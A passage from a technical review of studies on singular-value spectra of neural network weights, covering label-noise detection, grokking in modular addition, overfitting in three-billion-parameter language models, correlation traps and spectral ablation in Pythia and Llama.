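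Only the share of random labels and the random seed varied in the noise experiment. The share of random labels determined both the accuracy and the spectrum, so any statistic that changed steadily with it would have predicted accuracy. The weight norms did not, so the result is not trivial. Still, the 0.984 shows only that the exponent tracks label noise when everything else stays fixed, not that a given exponent means the same thing in networks with different training settings.

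This matters when an auditor finds a high tail exponent in one layer of a model whose training history is unknown. Many wrong labels in the training data could have produced it, but so could an unusual learning rate or width. The clean-data experiment doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly blame the labels, because that depends on how widely exponents vary among networks trained on clean data, which R² does not measure.

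Loftus built a working noise detector, but it needs calibration. Once fitted to five known noise levels, it predicted accuracy at other levels with an average error of 1.5 points on MNIST and 2.7 points on CIFAR-10. It also worked on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that contains human annotators' real mistakes. Its estimate was off by 3 points when about 9% of the labels were wrong and by 9 points when about 40% were. It underestimated the heavier noise because people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while the calibration labels were wrong at random. Calibration requires clean data and several training runs with the same architecture and settings, which someone with only a file of weights doesn't have.

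The auditor would also have to know which layer to examine. Loftus proposes the layer that compresses its input most, provided that it has at least about 50 singular values. In the MNIST network, the 512-to-256 and 256-to-128 layers both halve their input, so they tie under this rule. In a ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, the best predictor was the effective rank of a middle layer, not a tail exponent. The exponent also depends on the cutoff for the tail. For one typical network, it ranged from 1.47 to 1.87 as the share of eigenvalues in the tail changed.

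### Outliers in the input layer

These more detailed figures are for the two extremes, all true labels and all shuffled labels. They were measured on the input layer of each MNIST network, a 784-by-512 matrix, after both networks had fitted more than 99% of their training labels.

| Statistic | Before training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
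| Outliers | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail exponent | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Normalized effective rank, from squares | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the best-fitting Marchenko-Pastur curve | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The values before training match those for noise of this shape. The largest tenth of the noise eigenvalues gives an exponent of 6.5 without the 1 that WeightWatcher's formula adds, so these exponents are one lower than WeightWatcher's would be.

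Loftus took the edge from the untrained matrix, so larger weights alone can create outliers. For a random matrix of this shape, doubling every weight would turn about 48% of the eigenvalues into outliers, and multiplying by 3.3 would produce the full 76%. Memorizing random labels may simply require larger weights, and under this test that growth would look like structure.

But weight growth can't fully explain the difference. Effective rank and the distance from a curve fitted to the trained spectrum both changed more with shuffled labels, and neither changes when all the weights grow by the same factor. The difference also persisted when Loftus compared the networks at equal training loss, which rules out closer fitting of the labels as the explanation. However, a network with shuffled labels needs more updates to reach the same loss.

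The memorizing network had far more outliers but a lower effective rank. Both can be true because the outlier test counts eigenvalues above a fixed level, while the effective rank measures how evenly the total is spread across all the eigenvalues. Suppose a matrix has 100 eigenvalues, half of them equal to 5 and half to 50. All of them exceed the initial edge of 3.27, but the effective rank is 68, below the 72 expected from noise.

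The tail exponent and the effective rank also give opposite results for which network's spectrum is more concentrated. The exponent depends only on the largest tenth of the eigenvalues, which were more equal to each other in the memorizing network. The effective rank depends on the whole spectrum, which was less even in that network.

### Why the effective rank moves in both directions

In a convolutional network that Loftus trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank gave the opposite result. In a fully connected layer with 8,192 inputs and 256 units, the normalized effective rank fell from 0.985 to 0.691 with true labels, but only to 0.933 with shuffled ones. The memorizing layer still differed from noise in its tail exponent, which was 6.1, while noise of that shape would give more than 20.

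Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 until it fitted either true or random labels perfectly. Here too, the middle layers had low effective rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, extends the experiment to VGG-16, an image classifier, and an LSTM, a recurrent network trained to transcribe speech. Random labels gave higher rank in both, but the difference was less pronounced in VGG-16, and the LSTM was too small to memorize all its random labels.

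| Network and layer | Data | Noise value | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, input layer | MNIST | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Convolutional network, fully connected layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| MLP, middle layers | CIFAR-10 | – | lower | higher |
| VGG-16, middle layers | CIFAR-10 | – | lower | higher |
| LSTM, middle layers | Speech | – | lower | higher |

Different definitions could produce such a conflict. Loftus normalized the squared singular values, while Yunis and colleagues normalized the singular values themselves, left out the exponential of the entropy, and divided the entropy by the matrix's rank. Leaving out the exponential cannot change which of two matrices of the same size scores higher, but squaring the singular values can. But the two networks in the table with numerical values were measured with the same definition and still moved in opposite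 directions, so the definition is not the full explanation.

The optimizer and weight decay are also unlikely causes. Both of those networks and the four-layer MLP used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches of examples, and their listed settings don't include weight decay. The LSTM used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with weight decay of 0.1, but its result still went in the same direction as the four-layer MLP's.

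The layer's position is a more plausible reason. An input layer multiplies raw images, so each gradient step adds a combination of training images to each of its rows. Images vary much more along some directions than others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A network trained on random labels makes errors for longer, so it accumulates more of these updates. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows analytically that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the weights with those of the data. If the weights also grow most along the directions in which images vary most, the effective rank of the input layer will fall.

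The earlier argument that random labels need more directions than true classes may hold in inner layers, because they receive the network's own features instead of pixels. Yunis and colleagues likewise suggest that structure shared within true classes explains the low rank.

This explanation is untested. Memorization lowered the rank in only one case, which differed from the others in both its layer and its dataset, MNIST, so either could explain the result. Measuring the rank of a CIFAR-10 network's input layer and the MNIST network's inner layers, using the same definition of rank, would distinguish between the two explanations.

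High effective rank is not by itself a sign of memorization. In both networks with numerical values, training lowered the rank below the noise value for either kind of label. The rank fell by 15% in the MNIST layer and 30% in the convolutional network with true labels, and by 35% and 5% with random labels. An auditor who knew only that the rank had fallen by 30% could not tell whether the network had memorized or generalized. Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might also generalize. The thesis adds that language modelling may require some memorization of rare words, which could make a low-rank solution impossible.

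When Maennel and colleagues trained networks to memorize random labels and then trained them on new images, the networks learned faster than ones that started from scratch, even after accounting for the scale of the weights. The structure in the pretrained weights came partly from the images, so a difference between a weight matrix and a random matrix is not evidence that the labels followed a rule.

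Yunis and colleagues found another difference in the singular vectors when they compared each layer's main output directions with the next layer's main input directions. In networks trained on true labels, the middle layers aligned and stayed aligned, while with random labels the alignment appeared early in training and then disappeared. The alignment was surprising because a nonlinear function acts between the layers.

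### Lowering the rank on purpose

The label experiments vary memorization and measure rank, whereas Andriianov and colleagues varied rank and measured memorization. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, slightly below 1. Their method instead subtracts roughly the same amount from each, so small singular values shrink by a larger fraction. A step of 0.1, for example, reduces a singular value of 10 by 1% and one of 0.5 by 20%.

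They replaced between 10% and 60% of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on clean test data at the end of training. The networks included an MLP and a recurrent network, each trained on 3,000 MNIST digits. The advantage over ordinary weight decay grew with the share of random labels, reaching the 17.8 points reported earlier, and it coincided with less memorization of the wrong labels. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on four text-classification tasks, penalizing the singular values of the change from the pretrained weights. The gain there reached 4.6 points.

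This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the spectrum deliberately. It supports the claim that low rank can hinder memorization. But the penalty is the sum of the singular values, so it limits the size of the weights as well as their rank. The result also doesn't imply that a memorizing network must have high rank, as the MNIST input layer shows.

### A sign that fades once the labels are fitted

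Memorization may leave a clearer trace in the updates during training than in the final weights. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) studied the gradient that each training example produces in a classifier's last layer, which is the product of the network's error on the example and the features it computed. They subtracted the average gradient from each one, computed the covariance of the results, and calculated its effective rank from the eigenvalues. A high effective rank means the examples pull the weights in many different directions.

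In image classifiers trained with wrong labels, this rank rose as the network began to memorize them and fell once it had fitted them. It peaked at 29 with clean labels and at 97 when 60% of the labels were wrong. Bathula and Joshi also removed examples one at a time to see which contributed most to the peak. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 largest contributors had wrong labels. When the wrong labels were real annotators' mistakes, the figure was 94%.

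Memorized wrong labels had a median contribution of 0.071, compared with 0.00006 for correctly labelled images with unusually high loss, so difficulty alone does not explain the larger contribution.

The effective rank rises because wrong labels tend to add variance along weak directions, while clean examples share a few strong ones. Adding a little variance along a direction increases the effective rank exactly when that direction's share of the total variance is below 1 divided by the effective rank, or 3.3% if the rank is 30. The later fall is an experimental finding. Smaller gradients alone cannot explain it, because scaling all gradients equally leaves the effective rank unchanged.

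Computing this signal requires the training examples, their labels and checkpoints from the right part of training, so an auditor who had only the finished weights could not recover it. It also cannot yet serve as a warning during training. In several settings the signal began to rise before test accuracy fell, but the researchers defined the start of the rise as the point where it reached 20% of its eventual increase, which is known only after the run ends.

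### Overfitting in language models with three billion parameters

Language models rarely train on random labels, but they can overfit if they see the same text too often. Shehper and Vaswani trained ten models with three billion parameters on two billion tokens each, drawn from datasets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens. With a tenth of the data set aside for validation, training made about eleven passes through the smallest dataset and covered only a small part of the largest.

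They trained five models with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, and five with Muon, which makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. Loss on held-out text began to rise in two of the Adam models and three of the Muon models. The main measurements are of the unembedding matrix, which here covers a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

Stable rank did not distinguish the overfitting models from the others. It was about 15 to 20 in all of them, while noise of the same shape would give about 2,950. The largest singular value was about three times the next, so its square was about nine times as large. Stable rank depends only on the largest value's share of the sum of squared singular values, and that share changed too little to reveal overfitting. Effective rank, computed from singular values, distinguished the models under Muon but only slightly under Adam.

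The log-alignment ratio (LAR), which an earlier study of how to scale up training had introduced, separated them under both optimizers. It combines the weights with the vectors they receive. Let pᵢ be the share of the squared singular values that belongs to direction i, and let qᵢ be the share of the inputs' squared length that lies along that direction. For a matrix with n input dimensions,

LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …).

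The sum is large when the matrix stretches a few directions strongly and the inputs lie mostly along the same ones. Suppose a matrix has four input directions with weight shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Even with this spectrum fixed, LAR changes with the inputs. If the inputs' squared length is divided among the directions in the same shares, the sum is 0.52 and LAR is 0.76. If it is divided evenly, LAR is 0.50. If 70% of it lies along one of the weak directions and 10% along each of the others, LAR is 0.34.

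If k directions share both the weights and the inputs equally, the formula gives k = n^(2(1−LAR)). An untrained matrix has a LAR of about 0.5, which corresponds to all 4,096 dimensions. The Adam model with the largest dataset peaked at a LAR of 0.676, or about 220 dimensions. LAR also equals the base-n logarithm of the typical output size divided by the product of the typical weight and input sizes, so computing it doesn't require the singular values.

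After an early peak, LAR fell slowly and levelled off in models that did not overfit. In models that did, it fell much faster, and the decline steepened as overfitting approached. The changes look small because LAR is a logarithm to base 4,096. Adding up the reported slopes shows how much the sum inside the logarithm, which is the overlap between weights and inputs, shrank between step 1,000 and the end of training.

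| Optimizer | Overlap left, largest dataset | Overlap left, smallest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 87% | 31% |
| Muon | 72% | 13% |

LAR did better under Adam because overfitting showed up in the inputs to the matrix. The share of the largest singular value, p₁, grew in every Adam model, whether or not it overfitted. The share of the inputs along the same direction, q₁, levelled off near 4% in the models that did not overfit and fell steadily in those that did. The rest of the network produces those inputs, so the relevant change occurred outside the matrix. Under Muon, both shares fell, so the weights alone also indicated overfitting.

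The reason for the difference between optimizers is unclear. Shehper and Vaswani used Adam for the unembedding matrix even in the Muon models, so Muon could affect this matrix only through the rest of the network. But the Muon models were also trained with a learning rate four times as high and with weight decay on the unembedding matrix, which the Adam models did not have. Adding weight decay to two of the Adam runs hardly changed LAR. That check did not cover effective rank, so weight decay could still explain why effective rank worked better in the Muon models.

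LAR also depends on design choices unrelated to overfitting. In models that used the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, as many language models do, the peak dropped to about 0.56. A fixed threshold would have flagged these models even while they were healthy. Attention and MLP matrices trained with Adam peaked about 0.05 higher than those trained with Muon, which for a matrix with 4,096 input dimensions is a factor of 2.3 in effective dimension. In these experiments, the clearest sign of overfitting was the difference from a healthy model with the same design and training settings. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has yet tested whether keeping LAR high would prevent overfitting.

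## Spectra during grokking

The label experiments compared separate networks, some trained on true labels and some on random ones. Grokking lets researchers follow a single network as it goes from memorizing to learning a rule. The network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for thousands of steps, and then learns to answer them correctly. Its architecture, data and training settings stay the same throughout, so a spectral statistic that indicates memorization should change when the network generalizes. In the standard task, modular addition, researchers also know which rule the network learns, so they can calculate how many directions the rule requires.

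### The rule for modular addition

Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. There are 9,409 pairs of numbers, and the network typically trains on about a third of them. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer and found that it solves the task with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input numbers.

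The network uses a frequency k to place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/97. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The network then combines the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A candidate answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97), which equals 1 only when c is correct. Positions on the circle repeat every 97 steps, so the network doesn't have to compute the remainder separately.

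With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/97), or about 0.998, only slightly below the correct answer's score of 1. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

Each frequency takes two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) found that about four frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power in its transformers, which predicts about eight directions. On average, the strongest 7.7 of the embedding's 97 singular directions were enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy when the rest were deleted. There is no reason to expect a list of memorized answers to fit into eight directions, so the link between rules and low rank ought to hold here.

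### When the rank falls

Mehendale and Chopra trained the transformer from 30 random starting points. Every run fitted its training pairs within 250 steps. In 29 runs, test accuracy later reached 95%, which they call the onset of grokking, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This wide range helps test whether the rank fell because the network had finished memorizing. If so, it would fall at about the same step in every run.

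Weight decay complicates the measurement of compression. It multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step, so by step 4,000 the random initial component of the weights had shrunk to 2% of its original size. That alone lowered the effective rank of the MLP's input matrix, computed from singular values, to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later generalized. Compression was therefore measured from step 4,000 onward.

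After that step, the effective rank fell by a further 60% on average in the runs that grokked. The fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, however late the onset came. This measure was defined on the first 15 runs and then checked on 15 more trained for that purpose, in which the lag was 850 steps.

In seven control runs that memorized without generalizing, the rank fell by only 15–23%. Six of the seven used weaker weight decay, which changes the spectrum by itself, so only one closely matches the grokking runs. The grokking runs are a better control for each other, because at any given step some had passed the onset of grokking and others had not. The table gives the number of singular directions that account for 99% of the total squared singular values in the MLP's input matrix, for runs with the same weight decay.

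| Step | Runs before their onset | Runs after their onset | The run that never generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 | 43 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 | 32 | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 22 | 81 |

Training time therefore can't explain the difference. But only the steepest part of the fall comes after the onset. The fall begins about 1,900 steps earlier, when test accuracy averages 34%. In 28 of the 29 runs, it begins only after test accuracy has first reached 10%.

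Mehendale and Chopra also measured rank by counting the singular directions that each matrix needs to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. Across the matrices, this count was 27–53 at 3,000 steps before the onset, 11–17 at the onset and 9–14 at 3,000 steps after it. In most matrices, it fell at about the same time as the network lost the parts of its output outside the rule's frequencies. The part at those frequencies had formed roughly 900 steps earlier. The rank therefore seems to fall because the network discards its memorized answers, not because the rule appears.

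Some of the low rank in these transformers comes from the format of the task rather than the rule. The query matrices of the four heads together had only four significant directions in every run, including those that never generalized. The network gives its answer at the last position, which always holds an equals sign, so each head needs only one query vector. Someone who didn't know the format could easily mistake the low rank for a sign of a highly specialized mechanism.

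### Why studies disagree about the timing

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that Yunis and colleagues saw validation loss drop at the same time as low-rank solutions appeared in all the weight matrices. Truong found that one matrix, the embedding, keeps losing rank long afterwards. Truong's main experiments trained MLPs with a learned embedding on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the total size of the weights fixed. The embedding's effective rank, computed from squared singular values, came close to its final value 17,000 to 18,000 steps after test accuracy passed 90%, which is about as long as the network took to grok.

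The embedding's effective rank at the transition was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest, it was about 50 at the transition and later fell to about 7. A random 59-by-128 matrix would have an effective rank of about 47, so by this measure the embedding still looked untrained when the network generalized.

At the smallest weight size, the embedding never compressed. Its effective rank stayed at 42, although test accuracy levelled off near 99%. With weights 5% larger, the rank fell to 12. At the transition, the effective ranks in the two settings were 46 and 48, so measuring them then would not have distinguished the settings.

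Much of the disagreement about timing comes from measuring different points on the same kind of curve. Mehendale and Chopra recorded the steepest point, while Truong recorded when the rank had covered 90% of the distance from its value at the transition to its final level. If a rank approaches its final level exponentially, with time constant τ, it covers 80% of the distance in 1.6τ, 90% in 2.3τ and 95% in 3τ. Changing the cutoff from 90% to 80% or 95% would then multiply the lag by 0.7 or 1.3, respectively. In Truong's data, the same changes moved the lag from 1.0 times the grokking time to 0.65 and 1.46 times.

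The share of the fall that comes before grokking also depends on where the measurement starts. In a transformer without normalization layers, Truong found that 87% of the embedding's total fall came before grokking. Mehendale and Chopra's figure for the embedding is 78% when they include the early decay of the random weights, so the two studies broadly agree when they measure the fall in the same way. For the MLP's input matrix, measured from step 4,000, only 37% of the fall came before the onset of grokking.

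Architecture explains another part of the gap. When Truong added LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector, the share of the fall that came before grokking dropped from 87% to 25%. This comparison used few runs, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures. Truong also tested whether LayerNorm has this effect because it makes the network insensitive to the size of the embedding vectors. In that test, which was specified in advance, Truong normalized only the size of those vectors, and about 90% of the fall still came before grokking, so this explanation failed. In transformers trained until the rank settled, the rank measured at the transition was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the settled value.

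A rank can change again after it appears to have settled. In one MLP setting, the embedding had an effective rank of about 22 for a while after grokking. Then the total size of the weights doubled, and the rank dropped to about 4. An auditor with only one checkpoint could not tell which plateau it came from.

### The same task solved at nearly full rank

Mehendale and Chopra also trained an MLP with one layer of 128 hidden units, which square their inputs. Its first weight matrix takes the two numbers directly as input. The effective rank of this matrix, computed from its singular values, was 114.6 before training and 115.6 at step 15,000, when the network answered every test question correctly. The matrix's spectrum was therefore slightly flatter after the network had learned to add than at its random initialization.

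This network also uses Fourier features, but it spreads them over most of the 48 available frequencies. Each frequency takes four directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the two numbers. The training loss penalizes using fewer frequencies because the target output, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, has equal power in all 97 Fourier components. Leaving out one frequency removes two components and changes the outputs by √(2/97), or 14%.

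The effective rank did fall later, by about 10% by step 100,000, but the size of this fall depended on ε, a small constant in the AdamW optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients plus ε, which is usually 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero. Once the network has fitted its data, most gradients are smaller than ε, so AdamW divides by roughly ε itself and behaves like ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000. The researchers continued training three of the networks from step 20,000 with different values of ε.

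| ε | Effective rank at step 100,000 | Directions needed for 99% of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (at step 20,000) | 115.1 | 65 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 117.8 | 65 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 114.8 | 70 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 104.8 | 89 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 94.7 | 98 |

Test accuracy was 100% in every case. Gradient descent with momentum and the same effective learning rate of 100,000 gave an effective rank of 103.8, which confirms that the step size matters, not some other feature of AdamW. Weight decay limited the fall in effective rank, which was 15% without weight decay and only 0.5% with ten times the usual amount. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that less weight decay went with a lower rank in language models.

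In the table, the number of directions needed to keep the network's accuracy rises as the effective rank falls. Late in training, the strongest directions grow while the weak ones stay the same size, which lowers the effective rank. But because the hidden units square their inputs, the products of strong and weak directions also grow, so deleting the weak ones reduces accuracy more.

Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy can also mislead the opposite way, by suggesting compression that the outputs don't show. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number needed to keep 99% of the accuracy fell from about 110 to 65, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed at about 122. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong one had grown more than fourfold, so the network could lose more directions before any answer changed.

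### Imposing low rank during training

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether low rank causes generalization by limiting the rank from the start. They replaced a weight matrix with a product AB whose inner dimension caps its rank. This factorization changes training even when it does not restrict the rank, partly because weight decay on A and B penalizes the sum of the singular values of their product. They therefore compared each rank-limited product with one that could reach full rank.

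The MLP shows why this control matters. Grokking began at step 12,483 in the ordinary network, at step 1,667 when the first matrix was split at full rank, and at step 4,133 when the rank of the split was limited to 32. Low rank therefore seems to make grokking three times as fast when compared with the ordinary network, but it makes grokking take two and a half times as long as in the full-rank split, which is the proper control.

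The table shows the results for the transformer, with five runs per setting.

| Matrix | Highest rank allowed | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None split | – | 5 | 10,500 |
| MLP input | full (control) | 5 | 14,100 |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | full (control) | 5 | 18,050 |
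| Embedding | 32 | 1 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 | – |

The final solution uses about 13 directions of the MLP's input matrix, so limits of 32, 24 and 16 directions still allow it. None of these limits made grokking start earlier on average. Limiting the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, although the rule needs only about eight directions there. Training may thus require more directions than the final solution uses. The embedding-limited runs that did grok did so slightly earlier on average than their control, but that average excludes the runs that failed. More runs succeeded with a limit of 24 than with 32, which suggests that results from five runs are noisy.

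Mehendale and Chopra conclude that rank compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. It does not start before test accuracy begins to rise, it is much weaker in networks that only memorize, and imposing it early does not help. These findings are good evidence that low rank in these matrices does not trigger generalization. They do not show whether the transformer could still generalize if its rank were kept high.

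Truong and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind on activations instead of weights, measuring the spectral entropy of the vectors that enter a transformer's output layer. In all ten runs, the entropy fell below the same threshold before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Mixing these vectors to prevent the fall delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, or about 8,300 when they also kept the size of the weights at its usual level. Lower entropy may therefore help a network generalize, though mixing could also interfere with learning in other ways. In MLPs, the entropy fell but the network never grokked, so the fall is not sufficient for grokking. These results do not contradict the rank limits, because an activation spectrum can change without a matching change in the weights.

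In a result that Truong and colleagues cite, DeMoss and colleagues induced grokking with a penalty on the spectral entropy of the weight matrices, which favours low rank. This is harder to reconcile with the MLP of Mehendale and Chopra, where a penalty on the sum of the singular values delayed the onset of grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. The penalties differ, and making a network grok at all is a different effect from making it grok sooner. A direct comparison would have to apply both penalties to the same network.

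Generalization can, in principle, be delayed without compression. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) gives a mathematical construction in which accuracy jumps suddenly after an arbitrarily long delay, although the network's features never change. The delay arises because the model learns some components of the task much more slowly than others.

### Overfitting after grokking

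When training continues long after grokking, test accuracy can decline while training accuracy stays near 100%. Prakash and Martin call this late phase anti-grokking in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They produced it in an MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps, in a modular-addition transformer, and in a GPT-2-style model that had to combine pairs of facts.

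Both before grokking and during anti-grokking, a network has high accuracy on training data and low accuracy on new data. To look for a difference between the two phases, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and counted the outliers that remained in its spectrum, which they call "correlation traps". The counts below are totals over all the matrices they analyzed in each network.

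| Network | Before grokking | After grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, three matrices | 0 | 2.3 | 34 |
| Modular-addition transformer, eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 39 |

In the transformer, average test accuracy fell from 97% after grokking to 68% in the last phase. In the MLP, weight decay reduced both the outliers and the loss of accuracy. The MNIST counts do not fully agree. Elsewhere, the paper gives averages of 7.5 and 1 for the first two matrices at the end of training, and the third has only ten singular values, so the total could not exceed 19. Both sets of counts still separate the phases clearly.

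Before grokking, the networks had fitted their training data but could not yet generalize well, and the test found nothing. The test therefore detects something that happens late in training, and a network can memorize without it. This weakens the claim that spectra reveal memorization.

### What a shuffled matrix can reveal

Shuffling keeps only a matrix's entry values, so an outlier in a shuffled matrix must come from those values and not from correlations between weights. Either their average is far from zero or some of them are extreme. Prakash and Martin confirmed this indirectly by drawing entries at random from the same values, with repeats allowed. This gave an average of 33.8 outliers in the anti-grokking phase, compared with 34.0 for ordinary shuffling.

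A single large entry is a rank-one signal, so the signal threshold for random matrices determines how large it must be to produce an outlier in the spectrum. In an m-by-n matrix, the entry must exceed about (mn)^(1/4) standard deviations of the other entries. That is about 20 standard deviations for the MLP's 784-by-200 input matrix, but only 6.7 for its 200-by-10 output matrix.

The researchers tested both possible sources of the outliers, the mean and the largest weights, at one anti-grokking checkpoint, where 50 shuffles gave an average of 38.2 outliers. Subtracting each matrix's mean left 36.4, so the mean is not the explanation. They then set the largest weights to zero, as many in each matrix as it had outliers, which left 22.8. The remaining outliers must come from other large entries, because shuffling preserves only a matrix's values. Removing the most extreme weights also lowers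 the noise edge, which lets somewhat smaller weights produce outliers. The researchers instead interpret the remaining outliers as evidence that more than the largest weights is involved.

"Correlation trap" is therefore a misleading name for what the test measures. Prakash and Martin describe the term as operational and say that the outliers point to structures that appear to trap correlations. Extreme weights may do that in the original matrix, where their positions matter, but counting outliers in shuffled matrices cannot show whether they do. Prakash and Martin report that the outlier count tracked overfitting in both the language model and the modular-addition transformer, while kurtosis, a simpler statistic that measures how heavy the tails of the entries are, tracked it only in the language model.

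Removing the outliers provides the strongest evidence that they matter. The researchers shuffled the entries of each matrix and recorded the shuffle, then removed the outlying singular directions and put the entries back in their original places. They started with an MNIST network at 50.3% test accuracy, trained it for 3,000 more passes through the data, and repeated the removal during this training.

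| Treatment | Final test accuracy | Outliers left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8% | 37.8 |
| Editing the largest weights | 58.9% | 10.6 |
| Removing the outlier directions | 64.5% | 2.2 |

Editing the largest weights changed the matrices by the same total amount as removing the outlier directions, but improved on ordinary training by only about 60% as much. That improvement fits the explanation in terms of extreme entries. Neither treatment came near the 89% that similar networks reached at their best. The experiment started from a single checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much the gain varies between networks.

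Individual outliers can be harmful, useful or inert. To rank them without test data, the researchers removed them one at a time, fed the network random inputs and measured how much its output probabilities changed. The rank correlation between this score and the change in test error ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three networks. The method is not a purely static analysis of the weights, because it runs the model and, for the MNIST network, uses random inputs with the same mean and variance as real images.

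Prakash and Martin also found many outliers in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published. These outliers show that some matrices contain weights too extreme for the random baseline. It is unknown whether either model has overfitted, because Prakash and Martin did not test how the outliers affect the models' behaviour, and large weights could be harmless or useful, as some were in the small networks.

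## Removing parts of the spectrum from pretrained language models

In the grokking experiments, researchers knew which rule the network had to learn. Nobody knows the equivalent rules for a pretrained language model, but researchers can still delete part of a matrix's spectrum by setting some singular values to zero, then measure how the model's performance changes. If performance on a test hardly changes, the model made little use of the deleted directions on that test. Several groups have done this, and they seem to disagree about whether the smallest singular values are useless, essential or harmful.

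### Departures from randomness at both ends

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law, scaled to each matrix's variance. In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, W_O, which mostly stayed close to the law. In Pythia, value matrices near the output had many more large singular values than those near the input.

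Staats and colleagues conclude that the attention-output matrices learned little. Their evidence could have another explanation, because each of these matrices combines all the heads of a layer. Suppose that two heads read the same input direction but write to perpendicular output directions, and that each head's W_V and W_O have one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. The combined value matrix then has one nonzero singular value of √2, because both heads read the same direction, while the combined output matrix has two of 1. The value matrix looks more concentrated, although each head's two matrices are equally strong. Nobody has tested whether this happens in the three models.

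The more surprising departures were among the smallest singular values. Singular values can fall below the noise range only in matrices that are not square, because the range for a square matrix starts at 0. The MLP matrices in BERT and Pythia are four times as long in one dimension as in the other. If the squared singular values average 1, this shape gives a noise range from 0.5 to 1.5, so a singular value of 0.3 is as far outside the range as one of 1.7. Staats's group found such small outliers in Llama's key and value matrices, which have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, and in the MLP matrices of all three models, except for Llama's down-projection, the last matrix of its MLP.

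To test whether the unusual directions were related to language, the researchers ran text through the models and computed the principal directions of the vectors entering each matrix. For every input direction vₖ of the matrix, they recorded its largest dot product with any of these principal directions. In BERT's up-projection, the first matrix of the MLP, this overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the bulk. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and about 0.06 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

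In one Pythia layer, the largest singular directions of every type of matrix had begun to align with the activations by 1,000 training steps, but the smallest directions of the MLP matrices aligned mainly late in training.

The overlap is good evidence that training shaped these directions, but weaker evidence that they represent useful features, since Maennel and colleagues showed that even training on random labels aligns weights with the data.

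### Deleting a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues then sorted each Pythia matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much the model's perplexity on text from books rose.

| Matrices in Pythia-410M | Largest tenth deleted | Middle tenths deleted | Smallest tenth deleted |
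|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Large rise | Smaller rise, shrinking with size | Smallest effect |
| Attention output | Large rise | Little effect | Little effect |
| MLP up- and down-projection | Large rise | Small rise | Larger rise than for middle tenths |

The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025) adds that deleting singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix raised perplexity far more than deleting values inside it.

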